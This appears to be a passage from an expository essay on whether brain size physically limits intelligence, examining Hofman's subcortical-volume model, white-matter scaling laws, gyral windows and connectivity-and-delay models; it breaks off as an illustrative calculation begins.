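# Brain size as a physical limit on intelligence: white matter, wiring and neuronal integration

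## The claim and the anatomy behind it

Comparative neuroanatomists, who study how brains differ between species, ask whether a brain could keep gaining ability as it grew or whether its size would eventually get in the way. Mammal brains range from less than a gram in mice to several kilograms in elephants, and in larger brains the long fibers that link distant regions generally take up a bigger share of the volume. Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain because the fibers are longer. If both trends continue, growth should eventually stop improving neuronal integration, which is the combining of signals from distant parts of a brain quickly enough to guide one response. Michel Hofman, of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience, argued in *Evolution of the human brain* (2014) that a primate brain would reach this point, its maximum processing capacity, at about 3,500 cubic centimeters,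 two to three times the human size.

### Neurons, gray matter and white matter

Neurons are the brain's main working cells. *Brain Basics*, a primer from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS), divides the neuron into three parts: the cell body, the dendrites and the axon. The cell body holds the nucleus and keeps the cell alive. Dendrites are short branches that receive signals from other neurons. The axon is a single fiber, sometimes very long, that carries the neuron's own signal away and branches at its far end to contact other cells.

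Many long axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty substance that covers the fiber in segments with gaps between them. Hutchins, in *The Cerebral Cortex*, compares it to the plastic around an electrical wire. The impulse jumps from gap to gap, so it travels much faster than it would along a bare axon of the same width. The other way to gain speed is a thicker axon, but both myelin and added thickness take up room.

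Gray matter contains cell bodies, dendrites and short local fibers. White matter consists mainly of long axons, many of them coated in myelin, whose fat makes the tissue pale. The cerebral cortex is the folded sheet of gray matter on the outside of the brain. Most of the white matter in the human brain lies directly beneath this sheet and connects one part of it with another. Deeper clusters of gray matter include the thalamus and the basal ganglia. The basal ganglia help to start and coordinate movement.

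Hofman uses "subcortical volume" for everything in the brain except the cortex's gray and white matter. That includes the cerebellum, the finely folded structure at the back of the head. Other anatomists use "subcortical white matter" for the white matter just under the cortex, which Hofman counts with the cortex. By his figures, the cortex and its white matter make up about 80 percent of the human brain, which leaves about 20 percent as subcortical volume.

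As brains get larger, axons and their insulation occupy a rising share of brain volume. In Hofman's data, white matter accounts for 9 percent of the brain in the pygmy marmoset, a monkey small enough to sit in a hand, and about 35 percent in humans. People often misstate the hypothesis as a claim that larger brains devote a rising share of their neurons to long-distance connection.

The share of cortical neurons that connect through the white matter seems, if anything, to fall as the cortex gains neurons. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, estimated this share in a range of primates and rodents. Among primates it falls by about a tenth each time the number of cortical neurons doubles, and among rodents it does not change. They inferred the shares from surface areas, volumes and cell counts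 and did not trace fibers, and the margin of error on the primate figure only just excludes zero, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But they found no sign of a rise. White matter can still expand, because a larger cortex has more neurons in total and the axons that leave the gray matter have farther to travel.

### What a scaling exponent means

Biologists describe this kind of disproportionate growth with a power law, y = a·x^b, where x is the size of the whole brain, y is the size of some part of it, a is a constant that depends on the units, and b is the scaling exponent. If x and y are both volumes and b equals 1, the part keeps the same share of the brain at every size. Its share grows with brain size if b is above 1 and shrinks if b is below 1.

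Hofman reports that across monkeys, apes and humans, cortical gray matter scales with total brain volume to the power 0.985 and white matter to the power 1.241. If one species has a brain twice as large as another's, its gray matter is therefore larger by a factor of 2^0.985, or about 1.98, and its white matter by 2^1.241, or about 2.36. White matter's share of the brain rises by a factor of 2.36/2, or about 1.18, so a species with 30 percent white matter would have a relative twice its brain size with about 35 percent. This increase compounds with each doubling. On Hofman's curve, white matter takes up 22 percent of a 100 cubic centimeter monkey brain and would take up about 65 percent of a hypothetical primate brain of 10,000 cubic centimeters.

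The neutral exponent for surface against volume is 2/3, not 1, because an object that grows without changing shape gains surface only with the two-thirds power of its volume. Hofman calculates that a mouse brain enlarged this way to human size would have a cortex of about 480 square centimeters. The human cortex measures about 2,000 square centimeters and fits into the skull because it folds. An exponent of 0.85 would therefore mean that surface grows faster than it would if the shape stayed the same, even though 0.85 is below 1.

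*Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* (Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, 2021) used brain scans of 14 primate species and found an exponent of 1.10 for white matter, well below Hofman's 1.241, but a human white-matter share of 48 percent, well above his 35 percent. The results differ partly because the 2021 study plotted white matter against cortical gray matter, whereas Hofman plotted it against the whole brain, and because the study calculated its percentage from a total that excludes the cerebellum and brainstem. These choices don't explain the whole discrepancy, since Hofman's two exponents together imply an exponent of roughly 1.26 for white matter against gray matter.

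These exponents summarize differences between living species, each with its own evolutionary history, so they don't describe what would happen if someone enlarged one particular brain. The human brain is the largest of any living primate.

### Four limits that writers run together

The argument that animals cannot get much smarter because brains cannot get much bigger involves four separate claims, about brain volume, neuron number, neuronal integration and intelligence. Each step from one claim to the next needs its own premise.

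The most direct argument for a limit on brain volume comes from the scaling exponents. If cortical gray matter grows in proportion to the brain and white matter grows faster, the two together must at some size fill the whole brain. Hofman acknowledges that this extrapolation assumes the same exponents and general layout in brains far larger than any primate has had, and that new structures or further specialization could invalidate it. The width of the birth canal, the supply of blood and the removal of heat could also limit volume, but Hofman does not think they would do so first. He cites an analysis by Cochrane and colleagues, according to which heat and metabolism alone would not stop growth until the brain had reached at least ten times its present size.

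The number of neurons that fit in a given brain volume depends on how much room each one needs, which differs between groups of mammals. On the exponents that Ventura-Antunes and colleagues report, a doubling of cortical neurons goes with about 3.1 times the cortical volume in rodents but only about 1.96 times in primates. A rodent would therefore fit far fewer neurons than a primate into the same skull. Primate packing density may not be the maximum either, since smaller neurons would fit more cells into the same space. A fixed volume therefore limits neuron number only if something stops neurons from shrinking. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports one possible limit from the Cambridge neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, who calculated that axons thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometers would fire at random too often to be useful.

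A brain can have more neurons and more white matter and still be less well integrated. Ardesch and colleagues divided each cortex into the same number of regions and counted the proportion of possible region-to-region links that their scans could detect. The proportion fell from 52 percent in the Senegal galago, a small nocturnal primate, to between 31 and 37 percent in the great apes, including humans. White matter's share of the cerebrum rose over the same range of species, so that share is not a measure of integration. The proportion of direct links is not a sufficient measure either, because a network with few direct links can still pass signals in few steps if the links are in the right places. Brain size limits integration only if the usual remedies (faster axons, a few well-placed long connections, and the grouping of neurons into modules that link densely inside and sparsely outside)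 stop compensating at some size.

The last step, from integration to intelligence, gets the least argument. Hofman treats the complexity of cortical circuitry as a measure of intelligence, and does so again in a later book chapter that ties biological intelligence to problem solving (Hofman, 2015). By that measure, a limit on the circuitry is a limit on intelligence more or less by definition. But whether animals with more complex circuitry solve more problems is an empirical question, and some neuroscientists doubt that the anatomy is evidence of greater intelligence. Larger brains have more distinct cortical areas and more division of labor between left and right. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist interviewed by Scientific American, regards these features as workarounds for the difficulty of keeping a big brain connected: "It doesn’t tell us that the brain is smarter." By the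 same reasoning, a halt in complexity would not prove that ability had stopped growing. The argument still needs the premise that ability depends so heavily on brain-wide integration that gains in specialized processing, memory or learning could not make up for its loss.

### Measuring intelligence in people and in animals

In people, "intelligence" usually means performance on a set of tests of abilities such as reasoning, vocabulary and memory. Psychologists score the results against other people's, so an IQ of 100 is the average of a reference population. Brain size matters a little for these scores. Scientific American's *Does Brain Size Matter?* gives a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between the two in healthy volunteers. Squaring the correlation shows that size statistically accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the variation in scores.

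Researchers cannot give the same intelligence test to a crow and a cow, so they compare species roughly, by the complexity of their behavior, or use anatomy instead. The classic anatomical measure is the encephalization quotient, which divides a species' brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. Across mammals, brain mass increases with about the three-quarters power of body mass, so a muskrat with 16 times the body mass of a mouse has about eight times the brain mass. Scientific American lists quotients of 7.5 for humans, 5.3 for bottlenose dolphins, up to 4.8 for monkeys and 0.5 for oxen. Correcting for body size is appealing because a cow's brain is well over 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter. Much of the extra tissue presumably serves its larger body. But the quotient includes no observation of behavior, so it is circular to rank species' intelligence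 by it and then conclude that relative brain size is related to intelligence.

The two sorts of measure cannot be put on a common scale. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, and it has no zero or unit for expressing how many times as intelligent a human is as a macaque. Differences in brain size among healthy adults are also tiny compared with the 350-fold range across the species that Ardesch and colleagues scanned. We therefore cannot use a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 among people to predict what a brain of 3,500 cubic centimeters could do. Comparisons between species cover a wide range of sizes, but senses, bodies and ways of life change along with the brain, and so does what counts as a fair test.

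### Ceilings, optima and diminishing returns

Suppose intelligence had a common scale, and let f(V) be the ability of a brain of volume V with its design otherwise unchanged. With a hard ceiling, f rises up to some volume and then stays flat, or no larger brain can work at all. With an optimum, f rises to a peak and then falls. Both count as ceilings here because, under stated assumptions, growth beyond a certain size adds no ability. Diminishing returns are a weaker limit. Each added cubic centimeter helps less than the one before but still helps, and total ability may increase without bound, as the logarithm of V does, or approach a value that it never reaches.

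Hofman intends 3,500 cubic centimeters as an optimum, but he writes only that the brain becomes less efficient beyond this size. If efficiency means output per unit of volume, it can fall while total output still rises, which is diminishing returns. In the analysis by Cochrane and colleagues, as Hofman reports it, processing ability does peak, at about twice the present human volume, and humans are 20 to 30 percent below that peak. If those figures are right, there is room for a gain of about 25 to 43 percent. Laughlin told Scientific American that he doubts brain function has any hard limit comparable to the speed of light, and that he expects diminishing returns.

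The present size of the human brain is not evidence for any of these. The brain makes up about 2 percent of a person's weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. Natural selection could have stopped enlarging it while f was still rising, because the benefit of a further gain in ability would not have made up for the extra food required.

Evidence on whether a ceiling exists comes from geometric models, measurements across species, maps of brain networks, and comparisons of ability with brain size. Attempts to add connections with implants and grafts are also relevant, as are the communication problems engineers face when they build larger computers.

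## Hofman's volume model and its predicted maximum

Hofman predicts how much cortical gray matter and white matter a primate brain of a given size would contain, then subtracts both from the total volume to get the volume left for the rest of the brain. In his model, this remainder grows with brain size up to 3,500 cubic centimeters, then shrinks. He treats that turning point as the brain size at which processing capacity is greatest.

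Hofman (2001) introduced the model in a book chapter, *Brain evolution in hominids*, which sorted the possible limits on brain size into energetic and neural-processing constraints. He kept that division in his 2014 review. He thinks a larger brain could meet the energetic constraints. The human brain gives off about 15 watts, its blood vessels fill about 4 percent of its volume, and a circulation that pumped more blood at higher pressure could feed and cool a bigger organ. The neural-processing constraints are the layout of the tissue and the time signals take to cross it. The volume model deals only with layout and has no term for time.

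### Subtracting the cortex from the brain

Let V be the volume of the whole brain in cubic centimeters and S(V) the subcortical volume. With Hofman's exponents for gray matter (0.985 ± 0.009) and white matter (1.241 ± 0.020), the model is

S(V) = V − 0.503·V^0.985 − 0.0630·V^1.241

The constants 0.503 and 0.0630 are a reconstruction from two other numbers he published: S peaks at 366 cubic centimeters, in a brain of 3,575 cubic centimeters. At that size gray and white matter together must fill 3,575 − 366 = 3,209 cubic centimeters. Since S is at its peak, they must also take up the whole of the next cubic centimeter that the brain adds. Under a power law, a tissue's share of each added cubic centimeter equals its exponent times its present share of the brain. If G and W are the volumes of gray and white matter at the peak, this gives two equations:

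G + W = 3,209

0.985·G + 1.241·W = 3,575

They solve to about 1,591 cubic centimeters of gray matter and 1,618 of white. Dividing these by 3,575^0.985 and 3,575^1.241 gives the two constants. With them, one can work out the model at any size (volumes in cubic centimeters):

| Whole brain | Gray matter | White matter | Subcortical volume | Subcortical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 19 | 34 | 34% |
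| 400 | 184 | 107 | 109 | 27% |
| 1,400 | 632 | 505 | 263 | 19% |
| 3,000 | 1,339 | 1,301 | 360 | 12% |
| 3,575 | 1,591 | 1,618 | 366 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 2,214 | 2,453 | 333 | 7% |

In Hofman's model, at the human brain size of about 1,400 cubic centimeters, each added cubic centimeter consists of 0.44 gray matter, 0.45 white matter and 0.11 subcortex. White matter's share of the added volume rises as the brain grows, and at 3,575 cubic centimeters the subcortex stops growing. At 5,000, each added cubic centimeter would require 0.44 of gray matter and 0.61 of white matter, so the subcortex would have to shrink by about 0.05.

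The reconstruction roughly matches two of Hofman's figures that were not used to build it. In the reconstruction, the subcortex vanishes at a size of about 8,700 cubic centimeters, compared with Hofman's figure of roughly 8,750. The human subcortex is at 72 percent of the maximum, compared with his figure of about two-thirds.

### Two sets of white-matter figures

Some of Hofman's other numbers are 12 to 15 percent higher than the formula's. He predicts about 1,470 cubic centimeters of white matter in a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimeters, while the formula gives about 1,300. His white-matter shares are 22 percent at 100 cubic centimeters and 65 percent at 10,000, compared with 19 and 58 percent from the formula. Because the gap is similar each time, he seems to have used two white-matter curves with nearly the same slope and different starting heights. He calls the subcortical simulation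 "a conservative scenario" without defining the term, perhaps meaning that he started it from lower white-matter values.

If white matter follows the higher curve and the gray matter curve is unchanged, the peak falls from 3,575 to about 2,100 cubic centimeters, one and a half times the human size, and the human subcortex would already be at 92 percent of its maximum. But the higher curve gives humans a white matter share of about 41 percent, while Hofman reports about 35 percent. The lower curve gives 36 percent, so it is the better choice for a model that extrapolates from the human brain.

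### How far the peak moves

The position of the peak also depends heavily on the white-matter exponent. The table below changes only that exponent and keeps human gray and white matter at the volumes in the model. The peak in the 1.241 row is Hofman's own, and the other rows are recalculations.

| White-matter exponent | Peak at (cm³) | Subcortical volume at peak (cm³) | Subcortical volume reaches zero at (cm³) |
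|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 5,200 | 458 | 13,000 |
| 1.241 | 3,575 | 366 | 8,700 |
| 1.28 | 2,800 | 322 | 6,700 |
| 1.313 | 2,400 | 300 | 5,600 |

The last two exponents come from the same 2014 review. Hofman gives 1.28 for white matter against brain volume in all mammals with folded brains. Elsewhere he says that white matter grew with the 4/3 power of gray matter, which becomes 1.313 against the whole brain if gray matter keeps its exponent of 0.985. His stated margin of ± 0.020 on the white-matter exponent moves the peak between about 3,100 and 4,200 cubic centimeters. The margin on the gray-matter exponent matters less and moves it between about 3,400 and 3,800. An exponent of 1.10, which Ardesch and colleagues found for white matter against gray, would push the peak beyond 60,000 cubic centimeters, too high for the model to be useful for primates.

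If Hofman's lines are ordinary regressions, his error margins, even the ± 0.020, are probably too narrow. Ordinary regressions treat each species as an independent observation, but closely related monkeys have similar brains partly because they inherited them from the same ancestor. Miller et al. (2019) warn that regressions that ignore shared ancestry can give misleading estimates of both the exponent and how far a species such as ours departs from the line.

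The predicted peak is 2.5 times the size of the largest living primate brain. That is a long extrapolation, though perhaps not an absurd one, since the human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and the same lines fit both. A greater difficulty is that humans are the only species at the top end of the data. A peculiarity of the human brain, such as slightly more or less white matter than an ordinary primate brain of that size would have, therefore changes the slope of the line being extrapolated.

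The existence of a peak also shows little by itself, because any white-matter exponent above 1 would produce a peak and a zero somewhere, whatever the anatomy. The zero at 8,750 cubic centimeters therefore shows only that the present scaling relation cannot hold up to that size. Hofman accepts this and says that brains would never approach that point without a radical change in their organization. His argument requires the relation to hold up to 3,575 cubic centimeters and the turning point there to matter to the animal.

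### From subcortical volume to processing capacity

Even if the curve is right, Hofman does little to explain why a brain should process most when its subcortical volume is largest. He says only that beyond the peak the neocortex (in primates, nearly all of the cortex) would keep expanding while the subcortex shrank, and that primates with very large brains, such as those over 5 kilograms, "may have a declining capability for neuronal integration" despite having more cortical neurons. The curve is also so flat near its peak that it hardly identifies a particular brain size. In the model, subcortical volume stays above 90 percent of its maximum in brains from about 2,500 to 5,000 cubic centimeters, and is still at 91 percent at the top of that range.

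The step from volume to capacity also fits poorly with the rest of his argument. He measures intelligence by the complexity of cortical circuitry, and at the supposed optimum the cortex is still growing. To get a maximum, he needs a premise about how the cortex depends on the tissue beneath it. Parvizi (2009) offers one in an opinion piece against what he calls the "corticocentric" view of the brain. He argues that the higher functions arise from two-way connections between cortex and subcortical structures, not from the cortex alone. If so, a brain with almost no subcortex left would function poorly. But this doesn't establish how much subcortical volume a given amount of cortex requires.

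The answer changes where the maximum lies. If subcortical volume alone limits capacity, the peak is at 3,575 cubic centimeters, as Hofman has it. If more cortex helps as well, capacity must still be rising at that size, because the cortex is still growing while subcortical volume has leveled off. If capacity is gray matter multiplied by subcortical volume, for instance, the peak moves to about 5,400 cubic centimeters. If capacity depends on subcortical volume per unit of cortex, there is no peak in this range, because that ratio falls steadily from about 0.51 in a 100 cubic centimeter monkey brain to 0.23 in humans and 0.11 at 3,575 cubic centimeters. This last measure would give humans less capacity than monkeys, which seems like a good reason to doubt it.

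The cerebellum creates a more serious problem. Hofman reports that the number of neurons in it rises together with the number in the cortex, which supports the idea that a bigger cortex needs more tissue elsewhere. But he also reports that the cerebellum makes up about 10 to 15 percent of brain mass across different orders of mammals, which is very hard to reconcile with his curve. If we treat shares of mass as shares of volume, 10 percent of a 3,575 cubic centimeter brain is 357.5 cubic centimeters. The entire subcortex at that size is 366. That leaves under 9 cubic centimeters for the brainstem, the thalamus, the basal ganglia and everything else outside the cortex and cerebellum. The same calculation for a human brain leaves about 123.

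So either the cerebellum or the cortex must stop keeping pace before the brain reaches the predicted optimum. If the cerebellum stayed at 10 percent of the brain, the rest of the subcortex would peak at a brain volume of about 1,500 cubic centimeters, barely above the human size, and would disappear at about 3,700. With a cerebellum of 15 percent, the peak would come at about 900, well below the human size. This probably means that S is a poor guide to how large these structures need to be, rather than that humans have grown past their best size. The model gives these structures whatever volume the two regression lines leave over, rather than predicting their size from their functions or their connections with the cortex. Near the peak, that volume is a small difference between large numbers, so an error of 3 percent in the predicted cortex would change the subcortex by about a quarter.

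### The gyral window

Another of Hofman's geometric arguments bears more directly on integration. The ridges of the folded cortex are called gyri and the grooves between them sulci. Folding brings distant parts of the cortex closer together, and Hofman treats both folding and local wiring as simple design principles of the brain. But neurons in a gyrus can exchange signals with distant regions only through fibers that cross the gyrus's base. In their 1984 model of cortical folding, Prothero and Sundsten called the imaginary plane across this base the gyral "window".

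A gyrus has cortex down both sides, so the window of white matter between them is as wide as the gyrus minus twice the thickness of the cortex. A gyrus 12 millimeters wide with cortex 3 millimeters thick has a window 6 millimeters wide. If the gyrus narrows by a third, to 8 millimeters, the window narrows by two-thirds, to 2 millimeters. According to the hypothesis, larger brains have more but narrower gyri. At first the extra gyri more than make up for the narrowing, and the total window area grows. It peaks at a brain size of 2,800 cubic centimeters and then falls, even though the cortical surface keeps expanding. Hofman infers that integration would then get worse and responses slower. At the extreme, the windows would close and the neurons in the gyri would be cut off from the rest of the brain.

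Unlike leftover volume, the window has an obvious connection to communication between regions. But it works as a limit only if gyri get narrower as brains grow, and measurements indicate that they don't. Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between Gyral Size, Brain Size, and Head Impact Risk*, cite a study by Heuer and colleagues that found folds about 12 millimeters wide across primates with folded brains of different volumes. Zhang and Zhang then checked other mammals using photographs of brains. Their program marked the sulci, picked random points on the surface and measured the distance from each to the nearest sulcus. They estimated gyral width as four times the average distance. Widths ranged from 4 to 15 millimeters and had little relation to brain size, particularly among larger mammals.

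If width stays the same, the window probably does too. According to Hofman, once a brain exceeds 3 or 4 cubic centimeters, the cortex grows almost entirely in area rather than thickness. A bigger brain would then have more gyri of much the same build, and its total window area would keep increasing with the number of gyri. The windows could still become crowded if the axons passing through them got thicker, but that is a different argument from the one about narrowing.

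The photographs aren't strong evidence. Zhang and Zhang had few specimens for many species, depended on the quality of the images, and measured gyral width at the surface rather than the opening at the base. Some large brains, including the bottlenose dolphin's, also have narrow gyri, so no universal rule fixes their width. CARTA's *Number and Complexity of Cortical Gyrii*, from a California center for research on human origins, lists folding indices of 3.81 for the elephant and 5.55 for a pilot whale. The index is the total cortical surface divided by the exposed part, so most of the cortex in both animals is buried in folds. Elephant brains weigh several kilograms, so an animal can evidently live with a heavily folded brain larger than 2,800 cubic centimeters. The folding index doesn't measure how well the gyri of such a brain communicate.

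### What "constant design" assumes

Hofman qualifies the subcortical curve with the phrase "assuming constant design". Since the model describes how proportions change with brain size, this means that the rules of change stay constant, not the proportions themselves. A primate with a brain of 3,000 cubic centimeters would have the amounts of gray and white matter that the trend lines for living species predict, and the other structures would fit into the remaining volume.

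*The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, a study of human brain scans, found that in people with larger brains, connections between the two hemispheres did not increase as fast as connections within each hemisphere. A larger human brain is therefore not a magnified copy of a smaller one. This is compatible with constant design, provided that the shift continues in the same direction as brains grow, but it counts against picturing a 3,500 cubic centimeter brain as a scaled-up copy of ours.

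Differences between groups of mammals are harder to reconcile with a fixed rule. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues found that cortical folding increases with gray-matter volume to the power 0.164 in primates but only 0.052 in rodents. When gray matter doubles, the folding index therefore rises by about 12 percent in primates and 4 percent in rodents. The two groups share an ancestor, so at least one of them has changed its rule since they separated. Hofman's lines for primates don't rule out another change in a lineage under strong pressure for a larger brain. How readily such changes happen, and whether white matter could change as folding has, are separate questions. However, the narrow scatter around Hofman's lines suggests that monkeys, apes and humans have all kept much the same scaling rule.

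Hofman concedes part of this in his caveat about new structures and further specialization, although he sees no path of gradual improvement within the existing body plan (*Bauplan*). Larger brains are already divided into more cortical areas, and he suggests in the same review that specialization may be how they maintain their processing capacity. If the existing trend continues, we should expect more specialization. A model that leaves it out may be missing what has kept large brains working so far.

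### "Nearly reached the limits"

Hofman concluded in 2001 that with the human brain "we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", and he repeated this in the 2015 handbook chapter. That is a strange description of a brain that would have to grow to two and a half times its present size to reach its optimum. By his own account, our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in about 2.5 million years, from around the size of a modern chimpanzee's. The growth he still allows for is nearly as large in proportion.

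The conclusion makes more sense if "nearly" refers to capacity rather than size. If humans are at two-thirds of the maximum, a brain 2.5 times as large would increase capacity by only about 50 percent, or 39 percent on the reconstructed curve. Cochrane and colleagues also place humans fairly close to the peak in their model of signal speed and connections. Reading "nearly" this way uses subcortical volume to measure capacity, though, and by that measure a human brain has only about 2.4 times the capacity of a chimpanzee-sized brain of 400 cubic centimeters. A further 1.4-fold increase would be more than a third as large a step on a logarithmic scale. Whether humans are "nearly" at the limit depends on how much such an increase would improve ability, which subcortical volume doesn't measure.

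The phrase "biological intelligence" is also too broad for the model to support, even if every number in it were right. The lines come from monkeys, apes and humans, so at most they show where the brain layout these animals share would run short of room.

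## Models of connection number, length and delay

Hofman's volume model extends a measured trend but doesn't explain why white matter outgrows gray matter. Other models start from the nerve fibers, whose total volume is their number times their average length times their cross-sectional area. All three can change as a brain grows, and fiber thickness also affects signal delay. Whether such a model implies a maximum brain size depends on which of these quantities it holds constant.

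### The share of neurons that each neuron contacts

If each of U units in a network sends a link to every other unit, the network has U(U − 1) links. Ten units have 90 links and twenty have 380, so doubling the units roughly quadruples the links. The human neocortex has about 10^10 neurons, so linking each one to every other would take about 10^20 links.

If each neuron contacts a fixed percentage of the others, the number of connections rises with the square of the number of neurons. Ringo (1991), in *Neuronal interconnection as a function of brain size*, concluded from an explicit model that this percentage must fall as brain size increases. If it stayed constant, connections would take up much of any added volume, and the longer axons would slow the brain's computation. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon had argued for the same conclusion in 1990. Ringo inferred that larger brains may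 tend to be more specialized because interconnection between their neurons is limited.

The volume of wiring would grow faster than the number of neurons even if each neuron had only one fiber, because fibers are longer in a larger brain. Braitenberg (2001) imagined a cube-shaped brain in which every neuron has a fiber as long as the brain is wide. If all the fibers have the same cross-section, the volume V is proportional to N·V^(1/3), where N is the number of neurons, so V is proportional to N^(3/2). A brain with ten times the neurons would need about 32 times the volume, and its neurons would be about a third as densely packed.

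The percentage of cortical neurons that one neuron contacts falls as the cortex grows, at a rate that depends on how many neurons the larger cortex has. Karbowski (2003), in *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?*, starts from the observation that a cubic millimeter of gray matter holds about the same number of synapses, the contact points between neurons, in small and large brains. The average number of synapses per neuron is then proportional to G/N, where G is gray matter volume and N is the number of neurons, and the fraction of all neurons that one neuron contacts is proportional to G/N². For large folded brains, Karbowski takes N to rise with the 0.9 power of G, so the fraction falls with the −0.8 power. A human brain has about 615 times the volume of a rat brain, so by this rule a human neuron contacts a fraction of its cortex about 170 times smaller than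 a rat neuron does.

*Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling* (Changizi, 2001) gives a much gentler decline, with an exponent of −1/3. The formula G/N² gives the same exponent if N rises with the two-thirds power of volume, as in Braitenberg's cube. The exponent may differ between groups of mammals. If synapse density is constant, the cell counts of Ventura-Antunes and colleagues imply an exponent of about −0.2 in rodents and −1.1 in primates, so the fraction would roughly halve each time a primate cortex doubled in volume.

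By Karbowski's scaling, the number of synapses per neuron rises by about 7 percent for each doubling of gray matter. Each neuron still contacts a smaller fraction of the others, because the cortex grows much faster than the number of partners per neuron.

### Deriving the white-matter exponent

Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, proposed that white matter outgrows gray matter because the cortex has much the same local structure in all mammals while its long fibers have farther to go. The argument can be set out in a few steps, with W for white matter volume, G for gray matter volume and A for the surface area of the cortex:

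1. W is the total cross-section of the long fibers times their average length.
2. If each square millimeter of cortex contributes the same cross-section of long fibers, the total cross-section is proportional to A.
3. If the cortex is equally thick in every species, A is proportional to G.
4. If the brain keeps its overall shape, fiber length grows with its width, and so with G^(1/3).

Together these give W ∝ G × G^(1/3), or G^(4/3). But the cortex gets slightly thicker as it grows, so its surface area A increases more slowly than in step 3. Thickness scales with about the 0.1 power of gray matter volume, so A is proportional to G^0.9. The corrected exponent is 0.9 + 0.33, or about 1.23.

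Zhang and Sejnowski found that white matter volume scales as gray matter volume to the power of 1.23 across 59 mammal species, with a correlation of 0.998 between the logarithms of the two volumes. The sample ranges from a pygmy shrew with a cerebrum of 11 cubic millimeters to an elephant with one of 2.5 liters (de Lussanet, 2018, *The human and mammalian cerebrum scale by computational power and information resistance*).

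The close match doesn't prove that each step is right. Step 4 uses gray matter to set fiber length, although white matter also widens the brain. If fiber length is instead proportional to the cube root of white matter volume, the same argument gives an exponent of 1.35. Karbowski assumes that length increases more slowly and that fibers thicken slightly, and gets an exponent near 1.29. He lists published exponents from 1.22 to 1.33, depending on the species included, so volume measurements alone can't show which assumptions are correct. The claim that the scaling law is universal is also disputed, since *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* reports that different groups of mammals don't share a single law.

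The derivation doesn't require the number of long fibers per neuron to increase. It also sets no upper limit on brain size, because the formula gives a finite amount of white matter for any amount of gray matter. Signals would take longer to cross a very large brain, but the derivation includes no penalty for that delay.

### Areas, connectedness and delay

Karbowski brought time into the calculation. He divided the cortex into K areas, the regions that anatomists distinguish by structure and function, and asked how likely two of them are to have a direct link. Each area contains many columns, which are small groups of neurons with similar properties. He counted two areas as linked if at least one column in the first sends a bundle of fibers to the second. The probability of a link, Q, is then

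Q ≈ 1 − exp(−a·L²/(ξ²K²))

where L is the average length of fibers in the white matter, ξ is the width of a column and a is a constant that reflects the shape of the cortex. Column width hardly matters for the comparison between species. It ranges from about 0.23 to 0.40 millimeters in rats, tree shrews, cats, macaques and humans, with no trend by brain size. When Q is small, it is roughly proportional to (L/K)². A cortex with more areas therefore needs longer fibers to keep the same chance of a direct link between any two of them.

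Counts from anatomical studies give a Q of about 0.25 in rats, 0.27 in cats and 0.15 in macaques. These values depend heavily on where anatomists draw the borders between areas. For the mouse, a scheme with 24 areas gives a Q of 0.13, while one with six to eight gives 0.71 to 0.89. Comparisons between species are therefore meaningful only if the same method is used to divide each brain into areas.

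Karbowski then put the three ingredients of white matter together. The number of neurons rises as G^0.9, and fiber length is proportional to K·Q^(1/2). For the thickness of the fibers he used the fact that speed in a myelinated axon is proportional to its diameter. To cover a length L in an average time τ, a fiber needs a diameter proportional to L/τ. Multiplying number, length and squared diameter gives

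W/G ∝ G^(−0.1) · K³ · Q^(3/2) / τ²

Because K is cubed, adding areas sharply increases the white matter a brain needs. In the 11 species Changizi compared, the number of areas rose with about the 0.4 power of brain volume. If brains added areas at that rate while keeping connectedness and delay constant, white matter would have to grow with the 2.1 power of gray matter, so twice the gray matter would need 4.3 times the white. With the exponents anatomists report, twice the gray matter comes with only 2.3 to 2.5 times the white. As real brains get larger, therefore, connectedness must fall, delay must rise, or both.

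### Why white matter is separate tissue

Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, explained the separation of long fibers from gray matter as a way to keep local signals fast, even though running the fibers straight through the gray matter would shorten many routes. Their explanation also shows why a large cortex can't be one densely connected network.

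The model starts with a local circuit in which the branches of every neuron come close enough to those of every other to form a synapse. Very thin branches conduct slowly, while very thick ones make the circuit so bulky that signals have much farther to travel. In local branches without myelin, speed rises only with about the square root of diameter, so thickening them eventually increases the delay. Even at the best diameter, the delay rises with the two-thirds power of the number of neurons. If the acceptable delay is about a millisecond, the circuit can hold about 10,000 neurons, roughly the number in a cortical column.

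A human neocortex built on this plan would have delays of several seconds. Wen and Chklovskii compared it with a sparse plan in which neurons connect densely to their neighbors and each sends one long fiber to a distant circuit. In the sparse plan, the long-distance delay is about 20 milliseconds in humans and 0.6 milliseconds in mice. Their method ignores numerical constants, and they trust the results only to within a factor of about ten, but the difference between seconds and tens of milliseconds is larger than that margin.

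Long fibers that pass through a local circuit push its neurons apart and lengthen its connections. Thickening the local branches can't make up for this, because their diameter is already optimal. Long fibers can take a detour without losing time if they are thicker, because the speed of myelinated axons increases in proportion to their thickness. Gathering them into tracts outside the local circuits therefore helps once their combined cross-section exceeds that of a single circuit. Separation doesn't help in small networks or in networks whose long fibers are very thin.

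The theory predicts that the cortex is about 1 millimeter thick, which is the right order of magnitude, and that its thickness increases with the 4/27 power of brain volume, close to the measured 1/9 power. It is less accurate for small brains. It predicts that white matter in a mouse runs through the gray matter in branching pipes, but the real mouse cortex is a smooth sheet. Wen and Chklovskii acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that development or other functional needs may explain it.

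### When a ceiling exists

The following illustrative calculation, which is not a published model, shows how much a model's results depend on what it holds constant. Suppose that white matter makes up 40 percent of the human cortex (gray and white matter together), that gray matter increases in proportion to the number of neurons, that fiber length rises with the cube root of cortical volume, and that signal speed is proportional to fiber diameter. Let n be the number of neurons and v the volume of the cortex, both relative to the human values.

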